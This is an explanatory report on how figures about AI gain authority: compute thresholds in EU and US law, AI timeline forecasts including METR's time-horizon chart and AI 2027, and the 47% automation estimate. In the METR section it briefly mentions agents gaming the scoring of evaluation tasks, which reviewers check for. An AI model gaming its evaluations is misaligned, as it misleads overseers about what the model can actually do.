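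Two methods can also give different totals for the same model. For a large OpenAI run, apparently GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 35% utilisation the total would be between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5.0 × 10^26 operations. But Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Only the hardware estimate would place the model above California's threshold.

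In mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25, but it rated only nine of those estimates high-precision and could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10^25. Of the 33, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and that over 200 would do so by 2030.

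### What the count leaves out

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

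She argues in part that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the EU's threshold. At the same time, as budgets rise, more ordinary models exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold then covers models that are no longer exceptional and misses smaller ones with the abilities that worried its drafters.

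Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to the count. They can let it reason for longer when someone uses it, which takes no extra training, or use distillation, training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, far below the one-third at which the EU's guidelines make the modifier responsible. Pistillo and Villalobos treat several of these techniques as legal loopholes. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes in September and found that none imposed duties based on the compute used to run a model.

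### Does compute work as a first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute on narrower grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see it as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. Tests of a model's capabilities should then determine its developer's obligations. On this view, flagging a harmless model does little harm because it will pass the tests, and the serious error is missing a dangerous one.

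Models released since they wrote support both sides.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| o3-mini and o4-mini, 2025 | undisclosed | Probably not | No |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.74 × 10^24 | No | No |
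| EngGPT2, 2026 | 5.7 × 10^22 | No | No |

DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest evidence for Hooker's argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it by further training its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. GLM-4, a much weaker model from a year earlier, is above the threshold. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini probably fell below it, as R1 did.

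The compute threshold worked better for identifying companies than models. By mid-2025 Epoch had placed at least one model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI above 10^25 operations. If a law puts duties on the whole company, as the FRONTIER Act does with its yearly audit, it matters less that a small model falls below the threshold, because the company is already covered by its larger model. DeepSeek is a harder case because neither V3 nor R1 exceeded the threshold.

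Heim and Koessler's defence therefore fits the EU's law better than the American ones. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if other evidence shows that it is dangerous. In California 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so officials cannot bring a model like R1 under the law on other grounds.

Federal officials have since acted on evidence of ability alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a performance-based definition that covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would include efficient models like R1, but nobody can apply it before training ends, so it would lose the advantage that attracted lawmakers to compute.

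### A line that developers can see

Cambridge's and Digiconomist's estimates don't change how much electricity Bitcoin miners use, but a legal threshold can change how much computing developers use in training, because they know where it is and can plan around it. Developers also supply the figure that is compared with the threshold. Outside estimates are uncertain by a factor of three or more, so they can seldom show that a developer has miscounted a run near the threshold.

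*EngGPT2* (2026) describes how its developers calculated the model's training compute to classify it under the EU's rules. They counted about 250,000 chip-hours, with the chips running at 8% to 21% of peak speed. An outsider who knew the hours but assumed the typical 30% to 50% would have estimated about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing.

Several models were trained with just under 10^25 operations: Llama 3 70B used 6.3 × 10^24, Apertus 6.74 × 10^24 and Qwen-2.5 72B 7.9 × 10^24. Ordinary design choices could explain these totals, even though they look like avoidance. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens was a common choice, and it takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta and Alibaba also released their models in 2024, before the EU's duties applied. Real avoidance would be harder to spot, because a developer would shift its effort to distillation or longer reasoning, and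 the published total would look modest.

The thresholds have also become much easier to reach. The cluster reportedly used to train GPT-4 would have needed about 14 months to perform 10^26 operations. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about six days.

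Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as budgets grow if they want it to single out the few leading developers, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want it to catch a fixed level of danger. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reported that the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator only raise the threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they turned out to be dangerous.

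## How did forecasts of AI's progress gain authority, and how were they challenged?

In 2020, before lawmakers used training compute as a threshold, Ajeya Cotra used it in a draft report to forecast when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which was one of the largest funders of AI safety research and wanted to know how urgent that work was, so the report she circulated had influential readers from the start.

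### Brains, evolution and the price of computing

Cotra began by using biology to estimate how much compute the training might take, a method that became known as "biological anchors". If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person's first 30 years (about a billion seconds) take 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. She gave most weight to totals in between, many of them estimates for training a neural network as large as a brain in the usual way.

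She then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of an operation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of US economic output. Each anchor's date was the year in which developers could afford that much compute, and her forecast was a weighted mixture of those dates.

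If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.35 a year, or tenfold every 2.7 years. Once spending reaches its limit, a tenfold gain takes about 4.5 years. Setting the requirement a thousand times too high therefore delays the forecast date by only 8 to 14 years. But the smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or at least 46 years, so Cotra's median depended heavily on her judgement about how to weight them.

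Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that engineers would not build intelligence the way evolution did, so the brain's consumption is a poor guide to a machine's. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar brain-based calculation in 1988 and expected machines to match the brain by about 2010. Defenders answered that the anchors give a rough upper limit, because developers with enough computing power to repeat evolution's search would not need a cleverer method. That argument supports a latest plausible date better than a median.

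In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she now thought AI that could automate research would be enough to be transformative. Training GPT-4 soon took about 20 times the compute of her childhood anchor, but the model did not transform the economy, which fits the small weight she had given that anchor.

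### Two survey questions, 70 years apart

Surveys of AI researchers seemed to avoid such modelling, since respondents gave dates directly. The AI Impacts surveys, known mainly for their extinction question, defined human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

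| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, had already found the gap among 352 researchers.

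The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. The 774 people who answered the occupation question in 2023 had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work probably see more obstacles than people who read the words "every task". Neither answer is the considered forecast that a single date suggests. The direction of change is better evidence than either date, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, although by very different amounts.

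The Forecasting Research Institute defined its milestone more carefully when it questioned its standing panel in April and May 2026. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

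Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition that is easy to overlook. Panel members first gave the chance of this happening, with a median answer of 80%, and then gave a year assuming it does. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, a forecaster who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% in about 2057.

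The panel's AGI is also easier to achieve than the machines in the 2023 survey, which had to beat people at physical work too, and at lower cost. Yet the panel's experts gave a date three years later than the survey's. The two groups contained different people, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording, but the comparison shows that a forecast date means little without its definition.

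### How METR turns success rates into hours

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a measure of AI progress that did not rely on opinions about the future. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

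To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three successful attempts take one, two and four hours, the task length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring.

The researchers next fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve gives an agent an 80% chance on 30-minute tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour ones, the horizon is two hours. That is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, because two hours is four times 30 minutes and eight hours is four times two hours.

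Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed to the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons and proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of at most about 39 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

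People could grasp hours more easily than benchmark scores, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Supporters called it the most important chart in the world. Other forecasts soon used it as an input, though many readers misunderstood it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct common misreadings of its figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. The timed professionals were new to each problem, so an employee who knew the code would probably be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and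 much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

The 50% success rate also does not apply evenly across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third.

### Models outgrow the tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons again.

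| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Growth a year | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks made a large difference to estimates of recent growth. On the new set, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of starting year matters even more, since the same table gives a doubling time of 196 or 89 days depending on the year chosen.

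METR's horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend line fitted through them. On the original tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% range of 110 to 1,268. The new set gave 320 minutes, with a narrower but still wide range of 170 to 729. Only 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

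METR then began to run out of tasks hard enough to test models released in 2026. In February it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

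METR published a new set in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 trend, a doubling every seven months, would have taken the best models from just under two hours in spring 2025 to only about 12 hours by then.

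The models did worse on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both news reports gave the original chart's doubling time as about four months, but the 2025 paper had given it as seven.

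### What the critics of the chart found

Two statistical re-examinations in autumn 2026 broadly supported METR's trend but made the individual horizon estimates less certain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler noticed that METR treats each human time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the results, and only METR has the data to check.

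Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the scale of METR's chart. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When they dropped that assumption, difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the chart shows both as tenfold gains. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, at about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour in early 2025, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years. The objection applies less to the growth in 2026, which happened far above 30 minutes.

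Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the chart with data from inside the companies. He extended METR's measurements to newer models using their scores on a wider index of benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the resulting horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, much shorter than a working week.

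The two sets of figures can both be right. Company tasks depend on context that outsiders lack, and they aren't designed to be graded by a program. METR had warned about this. But Naam's comparison is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict when a company could do without its researchers, as *AI 2027* did.

### *AI 2027* and its curve

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story told in dated episodes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote it with others at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. In the story, AI takes over the coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

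AI 2027 backed its scenario with a computer simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One version started from METR's time horizon and extended it until AI could handle the longest jobs programmers do. In a large share of the runs, growth was superexponential, meaning each doubling took less time than the one before.

Under this assumption, the forecast date hardly depends on what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

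titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, aimed much of his criticism at this curve. A computational physicist, he had no objection to a simple model, and this one had about 300 lines of code. He objected that its authors had not justified the curve's shape, and that they gave fixed values, without a range, to some of the parameters that affected the result most. Lifland released a revised model on 8 June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of his objections still applied. A graph that the authors had shared also contained an error and showed faster growth than their model produced.

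The authors argued that theirs was still the least bad model available, and that publishing it let people like titotal find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* agreed with much of the critique but still defended using imperfect models. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Publication did let outsiders test the most important assumption, but few readers of the story opened the code.

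Readers could also easily mistake the date in the title for the authors' forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The simulation's median was December 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Unlike Mora and colleagues, who called their Bitcoin projection a "what if" only after critics attacked it, these authors published separate forecasts, but the title contained the earliest date.

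Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios also described the authors' July 2026 follow-up essay, in which they propose slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

### Later, then earlier

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the authors' dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, since it would have to be worth more to a company than a team of the best human researchers.

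| When | Who | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The *AI 2027* story | Coding automated | Early 2027 |
| 2025 | The simulation | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
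| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The early 2026 dates came from a new model that replaced the one titotal had criticised. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date forward by more than a year. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed with critics that the time horizon was a poor foundation for forecasts. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree widely about whether growth is superexponential.

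They added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was then 2, that it needed to reach 20, and that the gain above 1 doubled every five months. That gain must therefore grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives a date of roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date moves to about November 2027.

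All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. The AI Futures Project admitted that its authors might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views. Current uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times against a survey of Anthropic staff that gave a figure of 4 times.

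The forecast changed again within three months. In a heavily redacted study published in early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

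The authors now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They had good reason to revise their forecast after such a bad miss, but the new one relies heavily on a single uncertain estimate. With the lowest value in METR's range, 1.3 times, the same calculation gives AI a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January to improve security and alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

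The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers kept working, and the run can use what they discover during it.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
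|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause before one training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | (same estimate) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed making the longer one law. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model and slow the use of AI to build better AI. The estimates assume that companies keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

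Amodei's and Lifland's statements are compatible, because a company can lose its place in a race over six weeks without much change in when anyone finishes. Lifland wants a full pause in AI research, which gives him some reason to understate the effect of smaller steps, but he also said that two to three days was probably a slight underestimate. The ranking of the measures deserves more trust than the number of days, because the ranking follows from how each measure works, while the number comes from a model that had been badly wrong about the speed of progress a few weeks earlier.

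### Forecasts against events

By December 2026 forecasters had made enough short-range predictions for a comparison.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on a very fast 2025 | Plausibly an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | A little over 2 hours |
| *AI 2027*, on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, on OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
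| Cotra, January 2026, on the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November |
| Forecasting panel's experts, spring 2026, on the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The forecasts for 2025 were mostly too fast. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without large jumps. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours that month, half a year after Greenblatt's early date.

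Most forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress. Cotra admitted in March that her January forecast already looked much too conservative, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. That correction seems to have gone too far, because the current horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, was the top of the range she had first thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and its superforecasters expected it by 2028. Models have already reached that success rate if their 80% horizon is at least a fifth of their 50% horizon.

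*AI 2027* was less accurate about politics than about technology. In its scenario, China brings its AI companies together under the state by mid-2026. Its authors conceded in August that this had not happened, and by then they estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

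## Why does one number win out over its rivals?

The date in the title of *AI 2027* became better known than the later dates its authors forecast. Digiconomist's Bitcoin index and the estimate of 3 watt-hours per chatbot query also became better known than competing estimates, although their methods were no stronger. Scholars of numbers in public life offer three main explanations, each of which explains part of what happened.

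### Why people accept a number

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt explicit numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit rules while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its dams. Most of Porter's cases come from fields that faced political pressure and were too weak to resist it, according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024). Porter's *Culture of Objectivity* (1996) added that unwritten expertise works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal methods suit a large public of strangers.

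Reproducibility may explain why the EIA based its 2024 estimate of Bitcoin mining's electricity use on Cambridge's published method rather than Digiconomist's index, which nobody could rerun. It explains the index's earlier popularity less well. De Vries, who ran the index, sometimes adjusted the figure by hand, but its eight decimal places made it look as if a fixed rule had produced it.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens focus on what happens once a number is in use. They use the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour when they are measured. American law schools, for instance, changed their admissions and spending to rise in magazine rankings. Compute thresholds can have this effect on AI developers, whereas estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use have influenced other researchers more than miners.

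Some invented or unsupported statistics survive because they are useful, according to *Sex, Drugs, and Body Counts* (2010), a book edited by political scientists Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill. Goodman (2010), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Stats*, cited one example from the book, the claim that internet child pornography was a $20-billion-a-year industry. The figure drew attention after it came up at a congressional hearing and the New York Times reported it. Andreas said in WNYC Studios' *Sex, Drugs and Body Counts* that journalists on deadline need a number and rarely follow up on it.

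People are also reluctant to question figures about terrible things. Reason's *Zombie Statistics* (2018) traced a widely believed claim about campus rape to interviews with 76 students, whose offences may not have happened on or near a campus. However, a poorly supported figure can also be too low. A review quoted in *These corruption statistics are literally incredible* (2023) found no sound basis for some popular corruption statistics but warned that they might understate the harm.

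### Five advantages

The first figure published on a topic has an advantage because readers have nothing to compare it with. De Vries had this advantage with both Bitcoin and chatbots. It can end when someone with better data publishes, as Google did for chatbot prompts.

A vivid comparison or a daily update gives reporters something new to print. Digiconomist offered both, while Bevand updated his estimate only occasionally. His approach reached the White House and the EIA only after Cambridge adopted it and added a daily figure and a university's name. The method had hardly changed, so the presentation and the name must account for much of the difference in uptake, though it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

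Endorsement by a respected institution can lead people to accept a company's remark as fact, as when the Commerce Department endorsed the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A false attribution can have the same effect, as when a trade magazine credited the EIA with a figure like Mills's.

Repetition hides a number's original source. A reader who sees the figure of 3 watt-hours per query in several official reports may mistake it for several independent findings. Few people who heard the claim about "half of AI researchers" could have known that 162 people had answered the question.

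A company has to know whether a legal duty applies to it, so legislators need a single threshold and cannot use a range. This helps explain why California and New York copied the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Biden's revoked executive order. It does not explain why they chose 10^26 in particular, since the EU's threshold of 10^25 is just as clear.

### How far a first number pulls later guesses

People's estimates tend to be pulled toward a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

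Researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index:

index = difference between the two groups' estimates ÷ difference between the two anchors

Here the index is 20 ÷ 55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the anchor and 100% if they repeated it. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked students 15 questions about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. The anchors were low and high guesses from an earlier group, and the average index was 49%.

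Anchoring affects professionals too. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and roll dice loaded to give 3 or 9. Those who rolled 9 then proposed about eight months in prison on average, and those who rolled 3 about five, an anchoring index of roughly 50%. The effect has also replicated. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated four of the student questions with 36 groups and more than 6,000 people. The anchors moved answers by roughly one to two and a half standard deviations, which psychologists consider very large.

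The Forecasting Research Institute's volunteers may have reacted in the same way when they heard the odds of death by lightning before estimating the risk of extinction from AI. But these anchoring experiments last minutes and usually give people a single anchor, so they do not show how long it influences people once they hear a rival figure.

### The 47% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no study had yet quantified what recent technology meant for the future of employment.

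At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data. They labelled 37 as automatable. They then took nine characteristics from a US government database of occupations, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, which they thought would be hard for machines to match. An algorithm learned how these characteristics related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

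Every worker in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 counted as high risk. An occupation with a million workers therefore adds a million jobs to the high-risk total at 0.70 and none at 0.69. The 702 occupations employed 138 million people, so 47% is about 65 million jobs.

To test the algorithm, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it doesn't show that they were right. The procedure illustrates Porter's point because it turned a small group's judgements into hundreds of probabilities that looked impersonal.

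Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, questioned the labels themselves. The group had classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes giving advice and interviewing staff. The condition "given enough data" also left out the work of collecting information, which is an important part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland found no detailed justification for choosing those nine characteristics from the 246 in the database.

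### Nine per cent, or fourteen

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) made a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. Machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title may do different tasks. Using an international survey that asked workers what they did, the economists found that only 9% of US jobs were automatable. Even in high-risk occupations, most workers did some tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. A later OECD study also used data on individual workers.

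| Study | What it examined | Jobs at high risk | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Whole occupations, US | 47% | |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Individual workers, US and 20 other countries | 9% | 6% (Korea) to 12% (Austria) |
| OECD, 2018 | Individual workers, OECD countries | 14% | 6% (Norway) to 33% (Slovakia) |

The OECD's 14% depends heavily on the cut-off. Another 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%, so a cut-off of 50% would have given a headline figure of 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

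Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work* that truck drivers' tasks differ little from one driver to another, and that companies would simplify tasks to suit the machines. They also pointed out that the 9% study had used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so a female taxi driver with a PhD would seem safer than a man who had driven for decades. This is a fair criticism of the 9% figure. But both later studies started from Frey and Osborne's method, so none of the three figures is an independent check on the 70 labels.

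### How 47% beat 9%

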